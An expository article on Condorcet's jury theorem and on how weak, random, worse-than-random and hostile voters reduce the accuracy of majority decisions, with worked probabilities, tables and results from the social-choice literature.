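# How poor and hostile voters lower the accuracy of majority decisions, and how weighted voting limits the damage

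## Majority voting, voter competence and Condorcet's theorem

In majority voting, each member of a group casts one vote, every vote counts the same, and the option with more votes wins. Juries, medical panels and quiz teams use it on questions that have a correct answer. How often the group gets the answer right depends mostly on the voters. A group of fairly good voters who judge independently usually does better than any one of them. The same group can do worse than a single good member once it takes in people who guess, hold a false belief, or want it to fail. Weighted voting, in which some votes count more than others and some may count in reverse, can limit the damage.

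The mathematical study of the subject began with the Marquis de Condorcet (1743–94), a French mathematician and philosopher. In his 1785 *Essai* on the probability of majority decisions, he treated each vote as a judgment that may be mistaken and asked how likely the majority's decision is to be true. After his death his main result on voting was forgotten until the economist Duncan Black rediscovered it in 1958. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), the political scientist Bernard Grofman seems to have coined its present name, the Condorcet jury theorem, in 1975.

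### The model

A group chooses between two options, exactly one of which is correct. Each option is equally likely to be correct before the vote. Voter number i picks the correct option with probability p_i, which is that voter's *competence*, and this probability is the same whichever option is correct. The votes are independent, so learning that one voter was right does not change the chance that another was. The group decides by *simple majority*, which gives every vote the same weight, and a fair coin settles a tie. *Majority accuracy* is the probability that the group chooses the correct option.

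In *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth*, Grofman, Owen and Feld (1983) list nearly the same assumptions for Condorcet's theorem. They also assume that all voters are equally competent, and they mostly avoid ties by keeping the number of voters odd.

The requirement of even odds excludes more cases than one might expect. *Jury Theorems*, a handbook chapter by Dietrich and Spiekermann, gives the example of whether someone ate exactly 139 corn flakes this morning. Even if the true number is 139, nearly every sensible voter will vote no, because any exact number is unlikely. Voters are then almost always right when the answer is no and almost always wrong when it is yes, so no single figure describes their competence. A milder form of the problem arises in court if guilt is easier to detect than innocence.

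### Questions the model does not cover

The model needs a standard of correctness that exists independently of the vote. In a criminal trial the standard is clear, because the defendant either committed the crime or did not. Condorcet extended the idea to legislatures and elections. As Barnett explains in *The French Connection*, he considered the correct choice there to be the law or candidate that would best serve the common good.

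Many votes have no independent standard of correctness. Three friends who vote between an Indian and a Thai restaurant are reporting their tastes, so none of them can be mistaken in the relevant sense, and the concepts of voter competence and majority accuracy don't apply. Sometimes the wording determines whether this is the case. Dietrich and Spiekermann point out that asking British voters whether they "prefer" membership of the European Union collects preferences, while asking whether membership is better for the country poses a question that may have an answer. The 2016 referendum asked what the country "should" do, which could be read either way. Black rejected an independent standard of correctness in elections, and philosophers still disagree about whether moral and political questions have one.

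The arithmetic does not depend on how that dispute ends. Owen, Grofman and Feld (1989) observe in *Proving a Distribution-Free Generalization of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* that p_i can be read as the chance that voter i picks a given option. The formulas then predict which option will win, without assuming that any option is correct.

In an in-between case, each person votes on what is best for themselves. Voters can be wrong about this, but each is judging a different fact, so the model does not cover this case either. It also leaves out choices among three or more options, although Grofman and colleagues note that many procedures for such choices break down into a series of votes between two options.

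### Three voters of competence 0.7

Suppose three independent voters are each right 70% of the time. The majority is correct if all three are right or exactly two are.

- All three are right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343.
- Two particular voters are right and the third is wrong with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.147. Any of the three may be the one who errs, so exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.147 = 0.441.

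The majority is correct with probability 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784. The probabilities within each case can be multiplied because the votes are independent. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Marquis de Condorcet’s Jury Theorem and Democracy* (2022) explains that the cases can be added because no two can happen at once.

When two voters join one who would otherwise decide alone, they can correct a wrong decision or overturn a right one. They correct it when the first voter is wrong and both of them are right, which happens with probability 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.147. They overturn it when the first voter is right and both of them are wrong, which happens with probability 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.063. The difference, 0.084, is the gain in accuracy from 0.7 to 0.784.

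Adding one voter to an odd number of equally competent voters does not raise accuracy when a coin toss breaks ties. Two voters of competence 0.7 are both right with probability 0.49 and disagree with probability 0.42. The coin toss gives the right answer in half of the disagreements, so the pair's accuracy is 0.49 + 0.21 = 0.70, the same as a single voter's. Likewise, four such voters are as accurate as three.

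### Condorcet's theorem

Suppose now that n voters, with n odd, all have the same competence p, and let m = (n + 1)/2 be the smallest number that makes a majority. The probability that exactly h voters are right is the number of ways to choose those h voters, written C(n, h), times the probability of any one such pattern. Adding up every case in which at least m voters are right gives the binomial formula for majority accuracy:

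P(n) = sum, for h from m to n, of C(n, h) × p^h × (1 − p)^(n − h)

Condorcet's theorem describes how P(n) changes as the group grows. If p is above one half (and below 1), P(n) rises with every two voters added and approaches 1. If p is below one half (and above 0), P(n) falls with every two voters added and approaches 0. If p is one half, P(n) is one half for any group size.

| Number of voters | Competence 0.7 | Competence 0.6 | Competence 0.4 | Competence 0.3 |
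|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.600 | 0.400 | 0.300 |
| 3 | 0.784 | 0.648 | 0.352 | 0.216 |
| 5 | 0.837 | 0.683 | 0.317 | 0.163 |
| 11 | 0.922 | 0.753 | 0.247 | 0.078 |
| 101 | 0.99999 | 0.979 | 0.021 | 0.00001 |

Each column on the right mirrors one on the left, because a voter who is correct 30% of the time is wrong 70% of the time. Adding more such voters makes the group more likely to be wrong.

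The reason for the steady rise or fall is the same as in the three-voter group. Two new voters can change the result only if the existing votes are one apart. If the correct side trails by one, both newcomers must be right to save the decision; if it leads by one, both must be wrong to ruin it. Subtracting the second probability from the first gives the whole change in accuracy:

P(n + 2) − P(n) = C(n, m) × [p(1 − p)]^m × (2p − 1)

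The first two factors are positive whenever p lies strictly between 0 and 1, so the sign of the product depends only on 2p − 1, which is positive when p is above one half and negative when p is below it. For n = 1 and p = 0.7, the formula again gives 0.084. Grofman and colleagues state an equivalent recursion.

The majority's accuracy approaches 1 as the group grows because, by the law of large numbers, the share of correct votes approaches p. If p is 0.6, about 60% of a very large group will be right, and a majority needs only just over 50%.

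How quickly this happens depends heavily on how far p is from one half. With a competence of 0.8, the majority among 13 voters is already right with a probability above 0.99. With a competence of 0.51, the probability is only about 0.58 for 101 voters and 0.74 for 1,001, and it takes some 10,000 voters to reach 0.98. Condorcet wanted very high assurance for criminal verdicts, and *Condorcet and the Meaning of Enlightenment* (Daston 2007) gives the figure he calculated as 144,767/144,768, or about 0.999993. By the binomial formula, a jury of independent members with competence 0.7, deciding by simple majority, needs 109 members to reach that figure.

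### Why the result needs equal competence and independence

The step from n voters to n + 2 assumes that the two new voters have the same probability p of being correct as everyone else. If they are much weaker than the existing voters, adding them can lower majority accuracy, even when every voter is better than a coin flip.

Independence matters because a majority can correct some voters' errors only if the other voters don't make the same ones. If two of three voters with competence 0.7 always copy the third, the group is right 70% of the time, and adding a thousand more copyists would not help. Secret ballots do not guarantee independence, because jurors who never speak to each other still hear the same witnesses, and a convincing liar can mislead them all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such shared influences common causes and notes that they usually push votes in the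 same direction.

Condorcet knew that he was describing an ideal case. In the English version Barnett gives, he assumed voters "with equal insight", none with influence over the others, who all "opine in good faith". A later part of his book covers what happens when these assumptions fail, including unequal voters, mutual influence and bad faith. English readers could easily miss this because, as Urken points out in *Grokking Condorcet’s 1785 Essai*, the historian Keith Baker's translation for students omits the 28 pages in which Condorcet summarised that part.

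The theorem's least believable conclusion is that large groups are almost certain to be right. Electorates and expert bodies do make mistakes, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that theorems with such a conclusion "might be seen as arguments against their own premises". That seems right for elections, where millions of people share the same news and assumptions. The objection is weaker for small panels whose members gather their own evidence, such as doctors who each run a separate test, though a hidden common factor may still distort all the tests at once.

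### Poor, random, worse-than-random and hostile voters

A quiz team that settles true-or-false questions by majority vote can include every kind of bad voter. A *poor voter* is clearly less competent than the others, whether or not better than chance, such as a member who is right 60% of the time when her teammates are right 85% of the time. A *random voter* has a competence of exactly one half, such as a member who guesses on every sports question. A *worse-than-random voter* has a competence below one half, for whatever reason. For example, a member who learned geography from an unreliable book, and trusts it, will get most questions wrong where the book is mistaken. A *hostile voter* tries to make the group choose wrongly, as a member might after secretly betting on the other team.

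Competence measures how often a voter votes correctly, whatever his aims, so a hostile voter is not necessarily an incompetent one. A saboteur who knows the right answer 90% of the time, and always votes for the option he thinks false, has a competence of 0.1. If he knows nothing about the subject, his votes are effectively random.

Honest voters are right less than half the time when something pulls them towards the wrong answer. Ignorance alone would only lower their accuracy to that of a coin toss. Some questions are designed to mislead, such as a quiz question asking whether Sydney, the biggest city in Australia, is its capital. Evidence can also mislead by accident. Dietrich and Spiekermann describe an innocent defendant who happens to look exactly like the murderer caught on security camera. A juror who studies the footage carefully will convict, while one who paid no attention is more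 likely to be right.

A voter's competence therefore depends on the kind of question. Suppose someone is right on 80% of ordinary questions and 10% of trick questions, and one question in ten is a trick. Her overall competence is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73, even though she does far worse than a guesser on trick questions.

Dietrich and Spiekermann describe an argument that no voter's competence should stay below one half for long. A voter who learned that he was usually wrong could reverse all his judgments, which would turn a competence of 0.3 into 0.7. The argument works if the voter finds out that he is usually wrong. To do so, he needs to see enough correct answers afterwards to notice that he does badly on one kind of question while doing well on others. Jurors, for example, seldom learn whether their verdict was right.

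Condorcet's own account of error suggests a further obstacle. According to Daston, Condorcet used the word "prejudices" for false beliefs that people absorb from teachers, priests and other authorities and hold stubbornly. He thought that prejudices acquired in youth could rarely be removed in adulthood. A voter with such prejudices may see the right answer and still believe it is wrong.

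## When adding a weaker voter lowers a majority's accuracy

A quiz team of three members, each right 70% of the time, gets 78.4% of true-or-false questions right by simple majority. If two friends who are each right 60% of the time join, the team's accuracy falls to 78.15%, even though both newcomers do better than guessing. The loss is small here, but it grows quickly as the newcomers get weaker.

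### Adding two voters

Adding two voters to an odd-sized group can change the result only if one side leads by a single vote and both new voters back the other side. This is true whether or not the voters are equally accurate.

Feld and Grofman (1984), in *The accuracy of group majority decisions in groups with added members*, put this into a formula. Let A be the chance that the old group is one vote short, meaning that the correct side trails by one. Let B be the chance that the correct side leads by one. If the newcomers have competences q and r, and all votes are independent, then

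new accuracy = old accuracy + q × r × A − (1 − q) × (1 − r) × B

The middle term is the chance that the new voters correct a wrong decision, and the last term is the chance that they overturn a right one.

If every incumbent has the same competence p, the ratio of B to A is simple. Write the size of the group as 2m − 1. A one-vote win needs m correct votes and m − 1 wrong ones, and a one-vote loss needs the reverse. The number of ways to choose the m voters on the larger side is the same in both cases, so it cancels:

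B / A = [p^m × (1 − p)^(m − 1)] / [p^(m − 1) × (1 − p)^m] = p / (1 − p)

The result also follows without algebra. When a majority wins by one vote, the opposing votes cancel in pairs and leave a single vote. If 101 voters of competence 0.7 split 51 to 50, the majority is right with probability 0.7, the same as a single voter.

The newcomers therefore help only if (q × r) / [(1 − q) × (1 − r)] is greater than p / (1 − p). Taking natural logarithms turns the products into sums. A voter's *log-odds*, ln(p / (1 − p)), are zero for a voter who guesses at random, positive for competence above one half and negative below it. Adding two voters to an odd-sized group of equally competent voters raises its accuracy only if the newcomers' log-odds add up to more than those of one existing member. A voter of competence 0.7 has log-odds of 0.847. Two voters of competence 0.6 have 0.405 each, or 0.811 together,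 which is slightly less, so adding them to a group of 0.7 voters would lower its accuracy.

For three incumbents at 0.7, A is 0.189 and B is 0.441. The table shows what different pairs do to their accuracy of 0.784.

| Competence of each newcomer | Chance that the pair rescues a wrong decision | Chance that the pair spoils a right one | New accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.093 | 0.040 | 0.837 |
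| 0.6 | 0.068 | 0.071 | 0.7815 |
| 0.5 | 0.047 | 0.110 | 0.721 |
| 0.3 | 0.017 | 0.216 | 0.585 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.441 | 0.343 |

The pair at 0.6 lowers accuracy even though both members are better than chance. When they agree, they are right 69.2% of the time (0.36 out of 0.52), slightly less often than the one-vote decision they overturn, which is right 70% of the time. A pair needs a competence of about 0.604 to break even. Two coin-flippers who agree are right half the time, so they lower accuracy much more. Two voters of competence 0, such as saboteurs who know every answer and vote against it, defeat the team whenever its three members are not unanimous. The majority is then right only when all three members are, which has a probability of 0.343.

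The break-even point does not depend on the size of the group, but the amount of harm does. Two added voters can change the result only when the margin is one vote. With voters who are each right with probability 0.7, this happens 63% of the time in a group of three, 19% of the time in a group of eleven, and about once in 40,000 votes in a group of 101. Adding two saboteurs to the group of eleven lowers its accuracy from 0.922 to 0.790, while adding any two voters to the group of 101 makes almost no difference.

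The more accurate the existing voters are, the more accurate new voters must be to improve the majority's decisions. If each existing voter is right 90% of the time, adding two equally accurate voters helps only if each is right more than 75% of the time. If each existing voter is right 99% of the time, that threshold rises to about 91%.

### Unequal incumbents

When the incumbents differ in competence, the pair's log-odds must add up to more than ln(B / A), a threshold that depends on every incumbent's competence. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (Strnad, 2025) states this condition for any odd-sized group in which nobody's competence is below one half. For a trio at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, B / A is 0.468 / 0.192, or about 2.44. A one-vote decision in that trio is right 71% of the time, so the newcomers must exceed the same threshold as in a group of 0.71 voters.

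A group can test a pair without working out B and A. Ben-Yashar and Nitzan, in *Are Two Better than One?*, prove that a pair always helps if the two newcomers' log-odds add up to more than the best existing member's. The test works because B / A cannot exceed the best existing member's odds. Turning a one-vote loss into a one-vote win means switching one voter from wrong to right, which multiplies the probability by that voter's odds. Some pairs that fail the test would still help, as the trio with the 0.9 member shows.

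Ben-Yashar and Nitzan give an example in which two newcomers, who are right with probability 0.6 and 0.65, join incumbents who are each right with probability 0.7. The group's average competence falls, but its accuracy rises whatever the size of the group. With three incumbents, accuracy rises from 0.784 to 0.796. They also consider groups with only two kinds of voter, such as experienced and inexperienced judges, where adding one of each always helps if both kinds are better than chance.

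Adding two coin-flippers always lowers accuracy in an odd-sized group where nobody's competence is below one half and at least one member's is above it, because the coin-flippers' log-odds are zero while ln(B / A) is positive. Adding many voters who are slightly better than chance can also lower accuracy, at least at first. If a hundred voters of competence 0.51 join the three at 0.7, accuracy falls from 0.784 to about 0.62. It returns to 0.784 only when about 1,400 have joined, and then rises towards 1, as Condorcet's theorem implies. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) describes the same initial decline when the added voters are much less competent.

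The recovery depends on the newcomers keeping a fixed advantage over chance. If the accuracy of later voters gets closer and closer to 0.5, the majority's accuracy can fall arbitrarily close to 0.5, even though every voter does better than a coin toss. Strnad calls this the "Flooding Danger". He studies organisations that run mainly on computer code and let holders of their tradable tokens vote on decisions. Small holders have little reason to study the questions, so campaigns for higher turnout may bring in many voters whose accuracy is close to 0.5.

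### Adding one voter

A single newcomer to an odd-sized group can only create a tie, which a coin then settles. If the correct side trails by one, her correct vote wins half a decision on average. If it leads by one, her wrong vote loses half a decision. With q as her competence, the change in accuracy is

½ × [q × A − (1 − q) × B]

This is positive when q / (1 − q) is greater than B / A. If the existing voters are equally competent, a new voter therefore raises the group's accuracy only if she is more competent than they are, and lowers it if she is less competent. Adding a voter of competence 0.6 to the three at 0.7 lowers the group's accuracy from 0.784 to 0.7525.

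Adding a voter to an even-sized group raises its accuracy if she is right more than half the time, however good the other members are. Her vote matters only when the others are exactly tied, because any other margin is at least two votes. In a tie, her vote replaces a coin flip, which is right half the time, with a choice that is right with probability q, so the group's accuracy rises by the chance of a tie times (q − ½). After the first voter with accuracy 0.6 has joined, the four-member team ties 29% of the time. A second such voter then raises accuracy by 0.029, to 0.7815, the figure for the pair in the table. This recovers most, but not all, of the accuracy lost when the first one joined.

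*Decision Aggregation under Quantal Response* (2026) notes that a group with an even number of voters is exactly as accurate as it would be with one voter removed at random. If the vote is not tied, the leading side is at least two votes ahead and still wins after losing one. If it is tied, removing a random voter gives each side an equal chance of winning, as a coin toss would. Adding a fourth voter to a group of three is therefore like removing one of the four at random and letting the other three decide. Three times out of four, the newcomer takes an original member's place, so she lowers the group's accuracy if she is worse than the person she replaces.

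### The majority against its best member

The group could also let its best member decide alone, which amounts to starting with a group of one and asking whether the others should join. With one incumbent, A is 1 − p and B is p, so the log-odds rule for a pair applies exactly.

Grofman and colleagues compare two groups of three voters. In the first, the voters have competences 0.55, 0.60 and 0.70, and the majority is right with probability 0.673. The group would do better to follow its best member, because the log-odds of the two weaker voters add up to 0.606, less than the best member's 0.847. In the second, the voter at 0.55 improves to 0.65. The sum rises to 1.024 and the majority's accuracy to 0.719, above the best member's 0.70.

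A larger group can also be less accurate than one of its members. Shapley and Grofman give an example in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy*, where two voters with competence 0.9 and three with competence 0.6 reach 0.877 by majority, less than either strong voter alone. Grofman and colleagues report a rough guide for groups of up to 35 whose competences follow a normal distribution with a particular small spread. When average competence is below 0.55 or above 0.87, the majority usually beats the best member. Between 0.59 and 0.77, it does so only in groups of up to about 11. They add that these results need some qualification.

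A group can follow its best member only if it knows who she is. If it picks a decider at random instead, its accuracy equals its members' average competence. For the trio at 0.55, 0.60 and 0.70, that is 0.617, compared with 0.673 for a majority vote. Voting is therefore the better choice for this trio unless it can identify its best member, who is right 70% of the time.

### Plausible beliefs that fail

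Feld and Grofman show by example that comparing a newcomer with the group's average, its median member or its majority accuracy is not a safe way to judge her once the group may include someone who is right less than half the time. In the table, a group of (0, 0.8, 0.8) has one member who is always wrong and two who are right 80% of the time.

| Plausible belief | Group | Newcomer | Group alone | Together |
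|---|---|---|---|---|
| A newcomer better than the group's average helps it | (0, 0.8, 0.8) | 0.55 | 0.640 | 0.584 |
| A newcomer better than the group's median helps it | (1, 0.4, 0.4) | 0.51 | 0.640 | 0.614 |
| A newcomer better than the group's majority accuracy helps it | (0, 0.8, 0.8) | 0.65 | 0.640 | 0.632 |
| A person gains by joining a group with a higher average than her own competence | (1, 0.35, 0.35, 0.35) | 0.51 | 0.504 | 0.508 |
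| A person gains by joining a group with a higher median | (0, 0.8, 0.8) | 0.65 | 0.640 | 0.632 |
| A person gains by joining a group with a higher majority accuracy | (0, 0.8, 0.8) | 0.63 | 0.640 | 0.622 |

The most surprising case is the voter of 0.65 who joins (0, 0.8, 0.8). She is more accurate than the group, yet adding her lowers its accuracy. The formula for a single newcomer compares her accuracy with that of the group's one-vote decisions. The group is right by one vote when both good members are right, with probability 0.64, and wrong by one vote when exactly one of them is right, with probability 0.32. Its one-vote decisions are therefore right two times out of three, which is more often than she is. The group's overall accuracy is lower, at 0.64, because it is sometimes unanimous, and then it is always wrong.

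Merging groups can also lower accuracy. Feld and Grofman start with three voters whose competences are 0, 0.76 and 0.76, and whose majority is right with probability 0.578. Merging this group with an exact copy of itself lowers the accuracy to 0.544. With ten copies, or 30 voters, accuracy is 0.557, still lower than with the original three. Average competence is just above one half, so accuracy must eventually approach 1 as the number of copies grows, but it takes about 4,500 voters to reach 0.9.

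Some recruits who look bad can still improve a group's accuracy. Suppose a person of competence 0.51 is joined by three others at 0, 0.74 and 0.74. The recruits' average competence is 0.49, worse than guessing, but the majority accuracy of all four is 0.512. This corrects a remark by Grofman and colleagues a year earlier that new members can help only if their average is above one half. Recruits can also help when their own majority accuracy is below one half. Three recruits at 1, 0.29 and 0.29 would be right 49.6% of the time by themselves, but adding them to the same person raises accuracy from 0.51 to 0.52.

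### When nobody is below one half

Most of these beliefs become true if every voter is right at least half the time. Feld and Grofman prove that the group's majority accuracy is then at least as high as both the average and the median competence of its members. A person is therefore always better off joining a group than deciding alone if the group's average competence, median competence or majority accuracy is higher than her own competence.

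A weaker guarantee holds for the group when no member's competence is below one half. A newcomer then certainly helps if her competence exceeds the group's majority accuracy. In such a group, larger margins are more reliable, so one-vote decisions are the least reliable. These are the only decisions she can affect, and a newcomer who is more accurate than the group overall must also be more accurate than the group is in them. This reasoning fails for a group with competences (0, 0.8, 0.8), whose one-vote decisions are its most reliable.

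A newcomer who is better than the group's average or median member can still lower its accuracy. The group (0.5, 1, 1) is never wrong, because its two perfect members always outvote the third. Adding a voter of 0.9, who is better than the group's average of 0.83, lowers its accuracy to 0.975, because the vote is tied when she and the 0.5 voter are both wrong. Similarly, adding a voter of 0.6 to the group (0.5, 0.5, 1), whose median is 0.5, lowers its accuracy from 0.75 to 0.725.

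The proof that a majority is at least as accurate as its average member rests on a result about unequal groups. Moving a little competence from the weaker of two members to the stronger, with the average unchanged, lowers the chance that both are right and the chance that both are wrong by the same amount. When both are right, they can reverse a one-vote loss among the other voters, and when both are wrong, they can reverse a one-vote win. If nobody is below one half, the other voters are at least as likely to win by one vote as to lose by one, so the change cannot lower the group's accuracy. For example, three voters at 0.7 have an accuracy of 0.784, while voters at 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 have 0.80. An equal group is therefore the least accurate for its size and average, and by Condorcet's theorem even that group is at least as accurate as any one of its members, whose accuracy equals the average.

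Arrhenius and Markström (2024), in *More, better or different?*, state this result for every group with an average above one half, but small groups need the extra condition. A trio with accuracies of 1, 0.28 and 0.28 has an average of 0.52 but a majority accuracy of only 0.482, while three voters at 0.52 would reach 0.530. Arrhenius and Markström rightly warn against reading the result as an argument for variety. Because the average stays fixed, the unequal group must contain members better than that average, and the gain comes from them. Adding a weak voter to an existing group lowers the average, so the result gives no reason to do it.

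### Trading competence for numbers

A larger number of voters can still make up for some lack of competence. Adding two voters with accuracy 0.65 to three with accuracy 0.7 raises the majority's accuracy from 0.784 to 0.810. Grofman and colleagues list this possibility under the heading "Stupidity Can Sometimes Be Offset by Numbers".

They also give an approximate exchange rate for replacing a whole group with a larger, weaker one. If N voters have competence p, a group with competence p − x matches them when it has y extra members, where

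y = N × 0.25 × x × (2p − 1 − x) / [p × (1 − p) × (p − x − 0.5)²]

For p = 0.7 and x = 0.1, y is about 3.6 times N, so it takes roughly 50 voters at 0.6 to match 11 voters at 0.7. At 0.51 it takes more than 5,000, because the last factor in the denominator shrinks towards zero as competence approaches one half. The rate compares two separate groups, so it does not imply that the 11 better voters should admit a few weaker ones. Adding a few can lower the group's accuracy even where adding a very large number would raise it.

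### The weak voter's own choice

A voter who shares the group's aim and knows she would lower its accuracy does better by abstaining. This can be true even when voting is no burden to her and she has a definite opinion that is more likely right than wrong. Her vote matters only when the others are nearly tied, so her decision should depend on how accurate her judgment is in those cases.

*The Swing Voter's Curse* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1995) gives an example with two candidates, one for the status quo and one for a change. Everybody wants the change if its cost is low and the status quo if its cost is high. At least one voter knows the cost, but nobody knows how many do. The uninformed voters think there is a 90% chance that the cost is high.

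If all the uninformed vote for the status quo, only informed voters vote for the change, and they do so only when its cost is low. An uninformed vote for the status quo can then affect the result only when it is a mistake. If all the uninformed vote for the change instead, each would prefer to vote for the status quo. If they all abstain, the informed voters decide the result, and a single uninformed vote could affect it only by opposing a lone informed voter. So each uninformed voter is right to abstain, even though she is 90% sure which candidate is better.

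The name recalls the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who overestimated the value most. Feddersen and Pesendorfer prove the result for a more general election that also has partisans, who support one candidate whatever the facts. An uninformed, non-partisan voter who expects the same benefit from voting for either candidate is strictly better off abstaining. But in a large electorate where one candidate has many more partisans, she may do best to vote for the other one to offset them. Fey and Kim (2000), in *The Swing Voter's Curse*, corrected an error in the published proof without changing the result.

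Feddersen and Pesendorfer offer this as one explanation of why people who are already at the polls leave parts of the ballot blank. In Illinois in 1994, about 3.1 million people voted for governor, but only 2.1 million voted on a state constitutional amendment. Fatigue cannot explain the gap, because the amendment appeared before the governor's race on the ballot. Ignorance of the amendment might, though the vote totals alone do not show why people skipped it.

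*Aggregating Information by Voting* (McMurray, 2013) extends the argument to voters who all have some information. Their competences range from one half to 1, and all want the better policy to win. Each voter knows her own competence but not exactly how many others there are. In equilibrium, where each person's choice is the best response to everyone else's, people below a certain competence abstain and the rest vote.

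In a large electorate, a voter is just willing to vote when the square of her odds of being right equals the average participant's odds. Her log-odds are then half the average participant's, so two such voters together just match one average participant. This is the same condition as for adding a pair of voters. It applies to a single voter here because she does not know whether the number of other voters is odd or even. If it is odd, she has to match the accuracy of their decisions made by one vote, and if it is even, she only has to beat chance.

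If competence is spread evenly between one half and 1, the threshold is about 0.71 and 59% of the electorate votes. Average competence is 0.75, so some people with below-average competence still vote. If the best-informed person has a competence of only 0.51, the threshold falls to about 0.503 and 56% vote.

McMurray also proves that the most accurate voting strategy is an equilibrium. Making everyone vote would lower accuracy, and so would persuading people just above the threshold to stay at home. The model assumes voting takes no time or money. If it did, too few people would vote, and a modest push for turnout could help.

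Whether weaker voters abstain depends on whether they know how competent they are compared with others. McMurray notes that more people vote when they overrate themselves. Voters who are confident in a false belief are especially unlikely to abstain, and hostile voters don't want to.

Laboratory evidence suggests that people often understand the problem when told who is informed. *The Swing Voter's Curse in the Laboratory* (Battaglini, Morton and Palfrey, 2010) reports the first experiment on the theory, which varied the share of partisans and the initial odds between the two options. Participants adjusted their votes in the predicted direction, but by less than predicted and to varying degrees. Turnout, margins of victory and decision quality came close to the predictions. McMurray mentions a later experiment, by Esponda and Vespa, in which people failed to reason this way even in a very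 simple setting.

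## How many bad voters a large majority can absorb

In a large group of independent voters, the majority is nearly always right if average competence is clearly above one half and nearly always wrong if it is clearly below. Owen and colleagues prove this for any mixture of strong and weak voters.

The expected number of correct votes is the sum of the voters' competences. Subtracting half the number of voters gives the *expected surplus* of correct votes:

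surplus = (p_1 + p_2 + ... + p_n) − n/2 = n × (average competence − ½)

The number of correct votes has a variance equal to the sum of all the p_i × (1 − p_i). That sum is at most n/4, so the standard deviation is at most √n / 2. The surplus grows in proportion to the size of the group, while the standard deviation grows only with its square root. With an average competence of 0.55, 100 voters have a surplus of 5 votes and a standard deviation of about 5. With 10,000 voters, the surplus is 500 and the standard deviation is about 50.

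Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how likely a random quantity is to stray far from its average, turns this into a proof. The chance of a wrong decision is at most the variance divided by the square of the surplus, and this bound goes to zero as the group grows. *When is Condorcet's Jury Theorem valid?* (Berend and Paroush, 1998) gives the proof in a few lines, though Owen and colleagues had expected it to be "far from straightforward". According to the survey *The Poisson binomial distribution* (2019), Darroch proved that the most likely number of correct votes is always within one of the sum of the competences, however unequal the voters are.

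### The break-even share

Suppose a group consists of good voters with competence p, above one half, and bad voters with competence q, below one half. If the bad voters make up a share b of the group, its average competence is (1 − b) × p + b × q. This equals one half when

b = (p − ½) / (p − q)

The *break-even share* is the proportion of bad voters at which a large majority is no more accurate than a coin toss. A good voter, who is right with probability p, adds p − ½ to the surplus, the expected number of correct votes above half. A bad voter, who is right with probability q, subtracts ½ − q. One voter who is always wrong therefore cancels one perfect voter, five voters of competence 0.6, or fifty voters of competence 0.51.

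| Competence of good voters | Break-even share if bad voters are always wrong | If bad voters are right 30% of the time | If bad voters are right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 2.0% | 4.8% | 9.1% |
| 0.6 | 16.7% | 33.3% | 50.0% |
| 0.7 | 28.6% | 50.0% | 66.7% |
| 0.8 | 37.5% | 60.0% | 75.0% |
| 0.9 | 44.4% | 66.7% | 80.0% |
| 1 | 50.0% | 71.4% | 83.3% |

In a large electorate, 2% of voters who are always wrong can overturn the majority decision if the other voters are right 51% of the time. If the other voters are right 90% of the time, the majority can still be right when more than 40% of all voters are always wrong.

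If hostile voters know no more than the good ones and each vote against their own judgment, their competence is 1 − p, not 0. The formula then gives a break-even share of one half for any value of p. Hostile voters who pool their information and coordinate their votes can do more damage.

Accuracy starts to fall before the group reaches the break-even share of bad voters, and smaller groups lose accuracy sooner. For voters of competence 0.6, the break-even share is 16.7%. One hundred such voters are right about 98% of the time, but adding seven voters who are always wrong, or 6.5% of the enlarged group, cuts this to about 91%. With 10,000 good voters, it takes about 1,870 always-wrong voters, or 15.8% of the group, to cut accuracy to 90%.

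### Noise and bias

A random voter adds half a correct vote on average but also raises the number needed for a majority by half a vote. She therefore leaves the average surplus of correct votes over that number unchanged and only adds noise. A worse-than-random voter reduces the surplus, which biases the result towards the wrong option.

The normal approximation shows the size of each effect. In a fairly large group with enough random variation, majority accuracy is about

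Φ(surplus / standard deviation)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable, which follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, is below z. For 100 voters of competence 0.6, the surplus is 60 − 50 = 10 and the standard deviation is √24, or 4.9. Accuracy is therefore about Φ(2.04), or 0.98.

Adding 900 coin-flippers leaves the surplus at 10 but raises the variance from 24 to 249 and the standard deviation to 15.8, so accuracy drops to Φ(0.63), or about 0.74. If 20 always-wrong voters join the original hundred instead, they add no variance because their votes are fixed. But the expected number of correct votes is then 60 out of 120, which leaves no surplus, and accuracy drops further, to about 0.5.

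| Voters added to 100 of competence 0.6 | Surplus | Standard deviation | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 4.9 | 0.98 |
| 100 coin-flippers | 10 | 7.0 | 0.92 |
| 900 coin-flippers | 10 | 15.8 | 0.74 |
| 9,900 coin-flippers | 10 | 50.0 | 0.58 |
| 10 always-wrong voters | 5 | 4.9 | 0.85 |
| 20 always-wrong voters | 0 | 4.9 | 0.50 |
| 40 always-wrong voters | −10 | 4.9 | 0.02 |

No number of coin-flippers can push accuracy below one half, while 40 always-wrong voters make the group wrong 98% of the time.

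Enlarging the group without changing its mixture reduces the harm from noise. With 1,000 voters of competence 0.6 and 9,000 coin-flippers, accuracy is back to about 98%. Enlarging the group makes the harm from bias worse once the share of bad voters is past the break-even point. The majority is right about 30% of the time with 100 voters of competence 0.6 and 25 who are always wrong, but only about 5% of the time with ten times as many of each.

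### Ignorant electorates

Some defenders of democracy argue that a large electorate can choose well even if most voters know nothing, because the ignorant voters' errors cancel out and the informed minority decides the result. Romaniega Sancho (2021), in *On the Probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, calls this the "miracle of aggregation". In his version, a fixed share of voters always know the right answer and everyone else votes by coin flip.

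If 1% of voters are informed and always right, and the rest guess at random, the majority is right about 62% of the time with 1,000 voters, 84% with 10,000 and 99.9% with 100,000. This result depends on the uninformed voters being right almost exactly half the time. If they are right less than about 49.5% of the time, the average competence of all voters falls below one half. At 49.4%, a majority of a million voters is right only about 3% of the time.

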